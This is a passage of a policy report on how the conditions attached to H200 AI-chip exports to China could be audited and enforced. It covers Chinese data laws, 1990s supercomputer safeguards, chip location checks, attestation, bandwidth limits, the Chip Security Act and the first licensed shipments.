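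Export Compliance Daily reported that BIS added 18 parties to the Unverified List in April 2025 after checks could not confirm that they were legitimate and reliable, and that in September it added 32 parties to the Entity List, some of them for evading end-use checks.

### Chinese limits on handing over records

Even a cloud company that wants to cooperate may not be free to. Article 36 of China's 2021 Data Security Law requires it to get official approval before giving records to foreign courts or law enforcement. If it hands them over without approval, it can be fined up to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million (about US$700,000) if the consequences are serious, and can lose its business licence.

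The Personal Information Protection Law, also from 2021, has a similar rule for personal information, which would include engineers' names and IP addresses in an access log. A 2018 law on international criminal cases bars people and organisations in China from giving foreign countries evidence or assistance in such cases without approval.

A Chinese company would find it hard to argue that BIS is not a law enforcement body. In its reply to the June audit, BIS insisted on a correction stating that it "conducts law enforcement actions" and has special agents with full powers.

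Sending customer names to the American exporter is easier to defend because the exporter is an ordinary company. But under the January rule the exporter must pass those names to BIS, and Chinese officials could treat the arrangement as an indirect way of doing what Article 36 forbids. A cautious buyer would get approval before signing the contract.

The company could replace customers' names with codes before an inspector sees the logs. The inspector could still reconcile the capacity, which requires only each tenant's hours, but she could not examine the accounts without identities to check. Replacing names also helps more with the law on personal information than with the Data Security Law, which covers any recorded information.

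Tang and Tran concluded that the H200 conditions would be hard to audit once the chips were in China, partly because of shell companies and the close ties between civilian and military research.

### The supercomputer safeguards of the 1990s

The United States once had far stricter conditions for shared computers. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) listed 36 safeguards for powerful computers sent abroad. The agency, which later became BIS, chose which safeguards to attach to each licence. The buyer had to sign a plan accepting them, and the buyer's government had to certify the plan. The list later became supplement no. 3 to part 742 of the EAR, almost unchanged.

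The safeguards barred the buyer from connecting the computer to others outside the computer centre without American permission, and remote terminals generally needed permission too. A permitted terminal had to be as well guarded as the centre and use a dedicated line. Security staff had to validate each user's password and identity before the user could access the computer, and the terminal could use only a minimal share of the computer's resources.

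Staff had to inspect the usage logs every day and keep them for at least a year. The logs recorded the users, the times of use and the amount of computing used, and a separate log recorded the purpose of each project. The licence could also cap monthly computing time.

The software had to separate development from production. Users could write and test programs in development mode, but could not run a program with the computer's full resources until security staff and the exporter's representatives had certified that it matched the approved use. After that, nobody could change the program without their approval. The computer also recorded a statistical profile of each production job, which an inspector could compare with what the program was supposed to do.

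The exporter had to station representatives at the site or keep them readily available. These representatives were present when staff opened accounts and assigned passwords, and only they could change the operating system. A committee that included at least one of the exporter's employees approved every account. At a university, a panel of experts from each department also reviewed requests to use the machine.

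| | Safeguards available in 1996 | January 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Remote use | Only with US permission | Allowed, except for restricted parties |
| Programs | Staff certify them before full use | No review |
| Usage logs | Daily inspection, kept for a year | No requirement |
| Exporter's staff | On site or readily available | No requirement |
| Reports | Monthly | No regular reports |
| Outside audit of use | Quarterly, by an independent consultant | No requirement |
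| Government inspection | At least yearly, on short notice | BIS may confirm certifications by any method |

One safeguard barred any work on the computer "on behalf of restricted nationals", meaning people from countries such as Iran and North Korea. Staff could read the programs and examine the results, so they had some chance of noticing a breach.

India was the best-known buyer to accept conditions of this kind. It bought a Cray supercomputer for monsoon forecasting in the late 1980s, before the 1996 list. The United States had refused to sell it a more powerful model, and India set up a programme to build its own. The case shows that a government would accept foreign limits on who used its computer, but also that such limits encourage buyers to look for alternatives.

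By the 2000s, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually asked for much less. It said that about 90% of licences for the group of countries that included China and India came with what it called a "standard" plan, to which it could add terms if there were remote users. The plan, set out in BIS's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, requires no resident American staff and no quarterly consultant. The buyer promises to keep two years of usage data, admit US inspectors on short notice and let them analyse its programs. In BIS's *Sample of a "Standard" Security Safeguard Plan (SSP)*, the buyer also makes promises for "all the remote access end-users".

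The standard plan still bans "remote computational access" without permission, and defines computational access as the ability to create, load or execute a program. The definition excludes retrieving stored data and entering transactions in an approved program, such as a banking system. Under this definition, a customer who trains a model has computational access, but someone who types questions into a chatbot probably does not. The January 2026 rule would be clearer with a similar definition.

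Some of the safeguards remain. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) removed supplement no. 3 because a sample plan was available on the agency's website. It moved the requirement to submit a plan into supplement no. 2 to part 748, where it remained in August 2026. Exporters must still file post-shipment reports on certain high-performance computers under a separate section of the agency's regulations.

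The controls covered fewer machines over time because ordinary processors improved. In 2006 BIS raised the limits partly because Chinese groups had built some of the world's fastest computers by linking widely available parts. Strict terms for an American machine made less sense when the buyer could assemble a similar one without a licence.

It is unclear whether the surviving duty applies to servers full of H200s. The duty covers "high performance computers" sent to a group of countries that includes China, and parts that upgrade existing computers there. The EAR measure these computers by their speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which the H200 can do, although AI developers mostly use shorter numbers. The January rule does not mention safeguard plans. If the duty does apply, the buyer must sign a safeguard plan, and the standard plan would require the buyer to get BIS's permission for remote computational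 access. An exporter should ask BIS before assuming that the certifications are enough.

BIS could revive some of the old safeguards more easily than others. A cloud company can keep detailed logs and admit a consultant every quarter. But certifying each program in advance would be practical only for a few very large training runs, because the company may run thousands of jobs a day for customers who regard their programs as trade secrets.

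### Independent auditors and government visits

An independent auditor can do much of the work that BIS's officers don't have time to do. A team that reads Chinese and understands scheduling software could spend two weeks at the data centre each quarter, reconcile the capacity and examine 119 accounts.

An auditor who reports a breach may lose a client. The 1996 safeguards dealt with this by requiring the buyer to pay the consultant and both governments to approve the choice. The January 2026 rule sets similar conditions for the American laboratories that check the chips' specifications before export. A laboratory may not have a financial stake in any party to the sale or benefit from the export beyond its fee, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can disqualify it at any time. BIS could apply the same conditions to auditors who check how buyers use the chips.

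Government inspectors are not always impartial, even though the company does not pay them. Some of those who do end-use checks for BIS work for the Commerce Department's trade-promotion agency, which mainly helps American companies sell abroad. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned in 2025 that the two agencies had no guidance on separating these duties. Its report concerned firearms, but an official who promotes AI chip sales would have the same conflict when checking on a buyer.

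A company has more reason to cooperate with a government visit than with an auditor's. If the company refuses entry, an auditor can only report the refusal, while BIS can add the company to a list that restricts exports to it.

Chinese law may restrict a private auditor somewhat less, because a private firm is not a law enforcement body. If the auditor keeps the records in China and tells the exporter only whether the company passed, it can reasonably argue that Article 36 does not apply. The argument is weaker if the auditor reports to BIS. Either way, the auditor's staff would have to consider the Counter-Espionage Law, which since 2023 has covered documents and data related to national security.

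The two kinds of inspection would work best together. The auditor could do the slow work of checking accounts every quarter, and a BIS officer could visit once a year to count the chips and re-examine some of the accounts the auditor had passed. If the officer found false accounts among these, BIS could estimate how many the auditor misses and work out how large the next sample has to be.

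## Checking compliance through chips and networks

Auditors and BIS officers can spend only a few weeks a year at a data centre. Chips and network equipment can produce evidence every hour, and some designs could slow or stop forbidden work without an inspector. But researchers proposed many of these techniques to catch smugglers, so those techniques are better at locating chips than at identifying who uses them.

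### Measuring where a chip is

Location verification depends on the speed of light. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a version that builds on security features already present in advanced AI chips. In outline, it works like this:

1. The chip maker stores a different secret key in each chip and updates the firmware, the chip's built-in software, so that the chip can answer location requests.
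2. A reference server at a known address sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature, to be sure that the right chip answered, and notes how long the answer took.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the whole exchange takes 1 millisecond, the signal spent at most half of that on each leg, so the chip is within 100 km of the server:

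maximum distance (km) = 200 × round-trip time (ms) ÷ 2

A chip that answers a server in Oslo within 3 milliseconds must be within 300 km of Oslo. It can't be in Shanghai, about 8,100 km away, because an answer from there would take at least 81 milliseconds. The chip is usually much closer than the maximum possible distance, because cables take detours and the equipment needs time to respond. Each millisecond lost this way adds 100 km to that maximum.

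The method works less well near borders. Some data centres in Singapore and the Malaysian state of Johor are less than 40 km apart, so a check with a 100 km radius could not show which country a chip was in. For the cloud company in Shenzhen, timing from a server in Hong Kong could confirm that the H200s are still in the area, but moving a rack across town to a military institute would barely change the timing. If the chips were in Beijing and the nearest trusted server were in Seoul, the radius would be at least 950 km.

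Location verification gives no information about remote users. The server's message goes to the chip and back without passing through the customer's computer, so a chip near Oslo gives the same result whether the engineer using it is in Oslo or Shanghai. Location verification helps check compliance with a no-remote-access condition only indirectly, by confirming that the chips are still in the region where an operator has promised to screen its customers.

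Avellar and Grunewald propose that chip makers run the reference servers and that BIS periodically ask exporters or end users to start a check. They estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, and they think the system could be working within about a year. Engineers have built a rudimentary prototype on Nvidia's H100, which belongs to the same generation as the H200. The method cannot track a chip in a crate or a warehouse, because the chip must be switched on and connected to respond.

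A determined state could try to falsify the timing, take over a reference server or extract the keys. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that doing this for thousands of chips would be very difficult. Disconnecting the chips is easier, but he expects BIS to notice when they stop responding.

BIS would still need people to follow up on each silent chip, and many will be silent for innocent reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 would lose about 450 chips a year to ordinary failures, and power cuts would silence others temporarily.

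Avellar and Grunewald also propose a check that needs no network, though it too only locates chips. BIS would choose serial numbers at random, and the owner would have to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. If a tenth of a large stock had disappeared, a request for 29 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip.

### Nvidia's location software

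Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool, in December 2025. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of a report by *MIT Technology Review*, describes it as a way for customers to follow the performance of their chips across several data centres. The tool could also indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

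The software is optional, so a buyer that plans to resell its chips will not install it unless the exporter makes installation a condition of sale. Even then, the exporter needs the right to see the results, because the tool is mainly meant to inform the chips' owner.

According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia is developing a location check that measures communication delays between a chip and Nvidia's servers. It will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, so it would be useful for Blackwells in Norway or Malaysia before it was useful for the H200s that BIS licenses for China. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 is a precedent for requiring such a check. Data centres seeking a national authorisation had to be able to verify that their chips had not left the country, and Burga notes that BIS named delay-based checks as one way to do this.

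### Watching the edge of the network

Remote users reach the chips through routers and firewalls at the edge of the data centre, so an operator can monitor their connections there:

1. The equipment records when each connection starts and ends, the network addresses at both ends, and how much data flows in each direction.
2. Software looks up the outside address in a database that links addresses to countries and companies.
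3. It compares the result with what the customer told the operator about its staff and its work.
4. If the two do not match, the operator's staff question the customer or suspend the account.

Operators already collect such records to detect attacks and charge for traffic, so this needs no new technology. The operator sees the results first, and BIS sees them only if the operator or an auditor passes them on.

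However, a connection appears to come from the last machine in its path. If the engineer in Shanghai works through a server in Singapore, timing the connection from Norway does not reveal her, because the replies also come from Singapore. Blocking logins by country therefore works mainly against users who do not hide their location. An unexpected address does not prove bad faith, since many companies route all their employees' traffic through one office.

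Customers normally encrypt their traffic, so the operator cannot read it but can still see its volume. A customer training a model may upload a large dataset, send very little for several weeks and then download one huge file. A chatbot exchanges small messages with its users all day. If a customer that rented chips to run a chatbot suddenly downloads a terabyte, the operator has good reason to ask what the data was.

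### Slowing down what leaves

An operator can also limit how fast data leaves. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1 terabyte if each parameter needs one byte. Sending it takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about nine days at 10 megabits per second.

| What is sent | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 1 trillion parameters, 1 byte each | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 9.3 days |
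| Model with 70 billion parameters, 2 bytes each | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 3.1 hours | 31 hours |
| Model with 8 billion parameters, 1 byte each | 8 GB | 64 seconds | 11 minutes | 1.8 hours |
| Written answer of about 1,000 words | 6 KB | Under 1 ms | Under 1 ms | 5 ms |

The limit does little to enforce the access ban because a model's answers are so small, as the last row shows. At 10 megabits per second, a data centre can send out 208 such answers every second, or 18 million a day. Incoming prompts and commands are even smaller. A military institute could train a model, question it and read the results over a connection too slow to download the model in a week.

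A bandwidth limit could help enforce the buyer's promise not to pass model weights to undisclosed recipients, because it slows the transfer. If a transfer takes nine days, the operator has that long to notice and stop it. The limit does not help enforce the promise to keep restricted parties from using a trained algorithm remotely, because such use consists of short messages that need little bandwidth.

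Even for weights, the limit gives uneven protection. Small models can still be copied out quickly, as can the small add-on files that developers often produce when adapting an existing model. A start-up that BIS has approved may also download its own weights, and the limit has no effect on what it then does with them. The operator would need a separate fast line for approved downloads, which it opens only after checking the recipient.

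The limit must also be high enough for legitimate business. Suppose the company in Shenzhen uses all 1,024 of its H200s to run chatbots, and each chip produces 2,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second, at about four bytes each. The text alone would require roughly 66 megabits per second. If the limit allowed this much for the whole site, a terabyte could leave in 34 hours. Separate limits for each customer would work better, provided that one customer cannot open several accounts.

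Any operator can set such limits today with ordinary network equipment, but can also lift them. To check compliance, an outsider would therefore need either control of the equipment or a reliable record of its settings.

Burga proposes a different bandwidth limit, on the connections between chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. If the chipmaker sold chips in fixed sets, with fast links inside each set and slow ones between sets, buyers could not easily combine the sets for a very large training run. This would limit the size of a forbidden user's project without anyone having to identify the user. Changing a setting at the edge of the network would not be enough to add this limit to an H200 cluster.

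### Cutting the data centre off

If a data centre has no connection to outside networks, nobody can use its chips remotely. Users have to come to the building and bring their data. A company that buys chips for its own engineers could work like this, as banks and armed forces sometimes do, though it would be inconvenient. A cloud company could not, because it sells remote access.

A less drastic option is a private line to one named office. This suits a buyer with a single large customer, but the data centre's staff cannot see who is using the line at the other end or whether that office is connected to the internet.

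An inspector can check isolation by tracing the cables and searching for wireless equipment. The result is valid only for the day of the visit, since a technician can reconnect a cable in seconds. Isolation also does little to stop someone in the building from stealing model weights, because a pocket-sized drive can hold a terabyte.

Isolation also conflicts with location verification, because a chip cut off from all networks cannot respond to a reference server. Supporters of the Chip Security Act, a bill on tracking exported chips, acknowledge this conflict. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, points out that the bill would allow periodic on-site audits for data centres that work offline.

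### Attestation

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity or the software it is running. As in a location check, the verifier sends the chip a random number, but it does not time the reply. The chip signs the number and a summary of its firmware with its secret key and sends them back. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's records and compares the summary with that of the approved version. The random number stops anyone from replaying an old answer.

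An inspector could use attestation to count chips more reliably. US prosecutors alleged in 2026 that men linked to the server maker Super Micro had replaced servers already smuggled to China with dummies bearing copied labels and serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first, then using attestation to confirm that a working chip is present. A dummy server would fail attestation because it lacks the key needed to respond.

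For remote access, the verifier learns which chip is responding and whether its firmware is genuine, but not who submitted the job. In principle, an operator could extend the method to the software that manages logins and show BIS that every job must come from an account that passed screening. A front company whose documents met the screening requirements would still get access.

Current Nvidia data-centre chips can attest to their identity and firmware. Attesting to a whole cloud system is harder because it also includes processors, network cards and scheduling software from several makers, and operators update all of these often.

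### When the operator cannot see the work

The main commercial use of attestation is in confidential computing, which protects a customer's work from the company that owns the machine. The processor and accelerator encrypt data outside a protected area, and the customer sends its program and keys only after checking the attestation. The H200 supports this, so a hospital can analyse patients' records on rented H200s without the cloud company seeing the records.

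Under the January 2026 rule, the cloud company's procedures have to keep out forbidden uses as well as forbidden users. But if a customer works in the protected mode, the company cannot see whether the program is translating novels or analysing images of warships. It still knows who is paying, how many chips are busy, how much electricity they draw and how much data goes in and out.

The same technique also helps the buyer keep another of its promises, because a dishonest employee of the cloud company cannot easily copy weights that the machine keeps encrypted. Banning the technique on licensed chips would make monitoring easier, but it would also make theft easier and drive away customers with good reasons for secrecy. A ban might also achieve little, since most operators do not read their customers' programs anyway.

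A better compromise, if engineers can make it work, is to run a small monitoring program inside the protected area. The customer would inspect the program beforehand and confirm by attestation that the operator had not changed it. The operator would receive a signed summary of details such as the amount of computing and the type of job, but none of the data. Someone both sides trust would have to write the program, and it would have to work even when customers try to disguise their jobs. In 2026, no cloud company could buy a complete system of this kind for checking export conditions.

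### Metering and classifying the work

Metering measures how much computing each customer uses. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that cloud providers calculate it from their allocation and billing records with this formula:

operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

Take the Singapore company that wants 64 H200s for 90 days. An H200 can do about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 90 days are 7,776,000 seconds. If the chips run at 40% of their peak on average, the total is:

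989.5 trillion × 0.4 × 7,776,000 × 64 ≈ 2 × 10²³ operations

Adapting a small model for customer service might take 300 chip-hours, about 1/460 of that. So if the customer has described such a job, the meter will show that the description is wrong or incomplete, but not what the customer did instead.

The total also has to measure the same thing as the rule it is meant to enforce. The threshold in section 744.24 concerns capacity, not use over time, so an operator checking it needs a record of how many chips covered companies could use at any one time.

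Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud, so that they can catch those that split their work between providers. Each provider would then have to tell its competitors something about its business.

The records needed for this kind of metering already exist, but they belong to the operator. A meter inside the chip could sign its own totals, so the operator could not alter them undetected. Burga includes metering among the features that could reveal violations without exposing sensitive data. Avellar and Grunewald rate audits of the computing that providers supply as new and only moderately effective, even when the audits use ordinary records.

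Classification is the further step of trying to identify the type of job. Training usually keeps many chips busy together for a long time, with heavy traffic between them, while a chatbot's load rises and falls with the number of people using it. Power meters and counters on the chips can detect these differences. This could help an operator check whether customers that rely on the exemption for recommender systems are also training language models.

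Classification cannot identify what a program is for, because a chip performs much the same arithmetic for a civilian image model as for a military one. Some customers will also disguise their programs. An operator can use classification to decide which accounts to ask about, but in 2026 it is still too uncertain to justify cutting someone off automatically.

### Chips that need a renewable licence

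A chip-level licence would let an outside authority withdraw the use of chips that are already abroad. It is separate from the export licence that BIS grants to a company. A typical design would work as follows:

1. The chip leaves the factory with permission to run for a fixed time or a fixed amount of work.
2. Before the permission runs out, the operator asks the issuer, which could be the maker or a government agency, for a new one.
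3. The issuer checks whether the operator has met its conditions, for example by passing an audit.
4. If so, the issuer signs a permission for that particular chip.
5. The chip checks the signature and continues. Without a valid permission, it slows down or stops.

The operator could deliver the permission as a file, so the chip would not have to be online. This is why Burga calls the method offline licensing.

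The licence would not identify a remote user, but the issuer could refuse to renew it until the operator showed customer records that did. Without renewal, the chips would stop working when the current permission expired. With a 30-day permission, the Shenzhen company's 1,024 chips could still do about a quarter of the work of training DeepSeek's V3 before they stopped. Shorter permissions would limit this computing further, but a delay at the issuer's office could then shut down chips that a hospital or bank relies on.

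Makers could add a basic version through firmware, though a skilled owner could attack it more easily than a version built into the hardware. Burga warns that some of the mechanisms he describes, unlike location checks, may need years of research before makers can build them securely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends that governments start closely tracking chips already in use, because those chips lack sophisticated mechanisms of their own.

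Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who once designed chips as a physicist, has long supported the idea. Reuters reported in 2025 that he was planning a bill to stop chips from starting up without a proper licence. In November 2026, he said he would introduce a bill in the new year to require licences to operate advanced chips, according to Newsroom America.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require American officials to ensure that exported AI chips have a mechanism for detecting diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved it on 26 March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The Congressional Budget Office estimated that carrying it out would cost the government $12 million up to 2031, if Congress provides the money (*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026).

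Its supporters then tried to attach it to Congress's annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of that bill on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the bill contained new requirements for businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote within days. The tracking requirements were therefore close to becoming law.

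*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered for the defence bill in June, shows how the system could work. It would give the Commerce Secretary a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that go abroad. The term covers not only timed messages to a reference server but also periodic site audits and written assurances from a reliable company that it can account for its chips. The Secretary could choose different mechanisms for different regions and buyers.

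The required mechanism would have to show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern". Renting a chip to a forbidden user does not move it, so a data centre could meet this requirement while breaking a no-remote-access condition. Huizenga's text treats access mainly as a subject for study. The Secretary would first look for mechanisms to detect chips "illegally diverted or accessed", and later examine ways to prevent unauthorised use. The Secretary could also keep a register of each chip's location and current end user, which would help an inspector find the operator but might not list the operator's customers.

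The deadlines are long for a fast-moving industry. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the 2025 version allowed 180 days for the first requirement, and the committee's version allowed a year. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the bill passes. Rehman also objects that inspections need only be "periodic", with no requirement that they be random or at short notice.

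Another part of the defence bill could matter more for remote users. Shepardson and Freifeld reported that it would make the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to AI chips. That would settle who needs permission, but officials would still have to find out who was using the chips.

The same bill would bar exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, according to a former White House official cited by Shepardson and Freifeld. If Nvidia does release its location check on Blackwells first, the check would not cover the chips that American companies may still sell there.

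### The dispute over controls built into chips

Nvidia's main public objection, made in an August 2025 blog post, is that hackers and hostile states could exploit a built-in kill switch or backdoor, meaning a hidden way to shut down or enter a chip. The company said its chips had neither and should not have them.

China's government has the same fear about the United States. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had a backdoor. A year later, Beijing also condemned the plan to put the chip measures into the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

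Supporters of the Act answer that a location check does not need the ability to switch a chip off. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, described a draft that avoided mandatory kill switches and postponed more invasive features, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study. Huizenga's text says that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a kill switch or geofencing. This is weaker than a ban, because the Secretary may have other powers to require either.

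The security objection seems much stronger against renewable licences than against location checks. An attacker who takes over a reference server can falsify reports, which weakens enforcement but leaves the chips running. Whoever controls a licensing system, whether an attacker or a government in a trade dispute, might be able to stop thousands of chips. Foster's plan would have to overcome this problem, while a check that only measures delays largely avoids it.

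A second dispute is about whether the technology works. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. According to Newsroom America, Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying location software is "technically feasible to develop".

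The group also objects to the trade associations' demand that engineers validate the technology globally before Congress requires it, arguing that nobody can do that without first deploying it widely. It adds that chips already report their temperature and power use, so reporting their location too would be a small change. Doubts about feasibility are now a poor reason to oppose simple location checks, though a prototype does not show how often a worldwide system would raise false alarms.

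The trade associations also object to the cost. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that they called the requirements "burdensome". It also describes a worry that foreign governments will distrust tracked chips and buy elsewhere. That would hurt enforcement as well as sales, because American rules give the US less control over data centres full of Chinese chips.

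The Diffusion Rule would have let a company in many countries receive chips equal to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Burga proposed cutting this limit to 200 for riskier destinations, but keeping the higher limit for chips with approved security features as an incentive for buyers. Huizenga's text has a milder version, which would require the Secretary to report any recommendations for relaxing export controls on chips that have the mechanisms.

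Burga responds to privacy concerns by saying that timing a signal places a chip only within tens or hundreds of miles and reveals nothing about its work. That is a good answer for a check that only locates the chip, but it is less convincing for software that also sends an American company figures on how busy a Chinese data centre is. Huizenga's text would require the Secretary to explain how the rules apply in countries that restrict data exports, which would include China.

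Burga does not think these features would make it safe to sell advanced chips to China or Russia, because a state that owns the building and the machines has time to look for ways around them. He would use them only for exports to allied and neutral countries, such as Poland or Colombia, where they could help BIS supervise data centres.

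## What happened to the first licences and to chips rented abroad

Nobody has published the results of an audit or inspection of a data centre that uses licensed H200s. Information about the first year comes from company statements, congressional records and journalists. It covers chips exported to China under licence, chips smuggled into China, and chips that Chinese companies rented in other countries, which was generally lawful at the time. The January conditions applied only to the licensed chips.

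### Licences without deliveries

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China in return for a 25% surcharge, according to *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* (Albergotti, 2025). Chinese companies had reportedly ordered about two million of the chips by January, when BIS published its rule. *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* (The Next Web) reports that China first blocked the chips at customs, then two weeks later conditionally allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to import more than 400,000 between them.

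The licence conditions were a further obstacle. On 4 February, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026) summarised a Reuters report based on one unnamed source. According to that report, the US government had said about two weeks earlier that it would approve a licence for sales to ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, but Nvidia had not accepted several proposed conditions. These included the know-your-customer (KYC) requirement as then drafted, which was meant to keep China's military from using the chips.

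The draft is not public. A chip maker could object to such a term, arguing that it only sells the hardware, while the buyer runs the data centre and knows the customers. The buyer does have more of the facts, but the exporter holds the licence. If the exporter took no responsibility for the buyer's screening, BIS would have little leverage over anyone on the American side when that screening failed.

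By May, BIS had cleared about ten companies. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI* named Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD.com, Lenovo and Foxconn, and reported that each could buy up to 75,000 chips from Nvidia or through intermediaries. Quartz described Lenovo and Foxconn as distributors, and Lenovo confirmed that it was one of several companies approved to sell the H200 in China. When a distributor resells the chips, it has to pass the licence conditions on to the data centre in a further contract.

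None of these companies had received a chip. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate hearing that Beijing had not let them buy any because it wanted investment to go to China's own chip industry. Chinese officials reportedly also worried about hidden vulnerabilities, because the chips had to pass through the United States on their way to China. This route allowed the US government to collect its 25% even though American law forbids fees on exports.

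BIS kept approving buyers. In July it cleared the telecommunications company ZTE, Ferreira (2026) reported in *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200 AI*. The same day, 14 July, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached China or Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

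Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three unnamed people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Even if they are right, this does not show that reviewers skipped any particular check.

### The first chips go to Hong Kong

In August, the *Financial Times* reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in the preceding weeks, the first sizeable deliveries. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China was granting import licences case by case and that most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Beijing wanted to protect domestic chip makers, but it let companies send the chips to Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland's customs border. Engineers on the mainland could use them there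 over a network.

Remote use was therefore part of the arrangement from the start. It did not breach the January conditions, because the EAR treat Hong Kong as part of China and a buyer's own engineers may log in from another city. If Tencent rented the Hong Kong chips to other companies, the access ban and the user list would apply as they would in Shenzhen.

Inspections might be slightly easier in Hong Kong. It has its own legal system, so a company could argue that the mainland's Data Security Law doesn't cover logs stored there, and that an American inspector can see them without official approval. A mainland parent company would still be unlikely to hand over the logs against Beijing's wishes.

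It is hard to say how many licensed chips are in use. *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」* (彭, 2026) cites a Reuters report of 5 November that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter the mainland. But Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia's licensed sales to China in its third quarter came to only $2.4 billion. If that sum had paid for 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, far less than the roughly $61,500 per H200 that a Chinese university paid a reseller in October.

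At the university's price, $2.4 billion would buy about 39,000 chips, and at half that price about 78,000. Both figures are far below the estimate of 600,000, and sales in the previous quarter, at less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, were too small to explain the difference. The estimate may include chips that Nvidia had not yet counted as sold, or it may be too high. Judging by revenue, which is the better guide, Nvidia probably delivered tens of thousands of chips, most of them after July.

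Nvidia then stopped licensed sales to China of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company's forecast included no further sales of this kind.

### What the released records contain

Two days later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee announced in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) that its chairman was making licence information public, which the Export Control Reform Act permits when secrecy would be against the national interest. According to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), companies had asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,868, or about 26%.

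| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17.0% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 8.5% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 4.9% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| All other buyers | 607,868 | 69.1% |

As of 11 May, the records listed the chips as "approved, not shipped". J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), a page on an automated news site, puts the number of applications at 21. If that is right, the average licence was for almost 42,000 chips, about 41 times as many as in the 1,024-chip data centre in the earlier inspection example. The buyer could also spread them over many sites.

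Tencent's figure of 150,000 chips is twice the reported cap of 75,000 per company, and also more than the 100,000 that the *Financial Times* gave as the cap in August. The cap may apply to each subsidiary, or to each chip maker's products separately, since the records cover AMD's MI325X as well as the H200. Either way, it would only weakly limit the computing power of a whole corporate group.

The committee said the risk of diversion was rated "low" in every application. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) attributes these ratings to Nvidia's and AMD's applications. Giving Alibaba and an unknown firm founded last year the same rating does not help an official decide which to visit.

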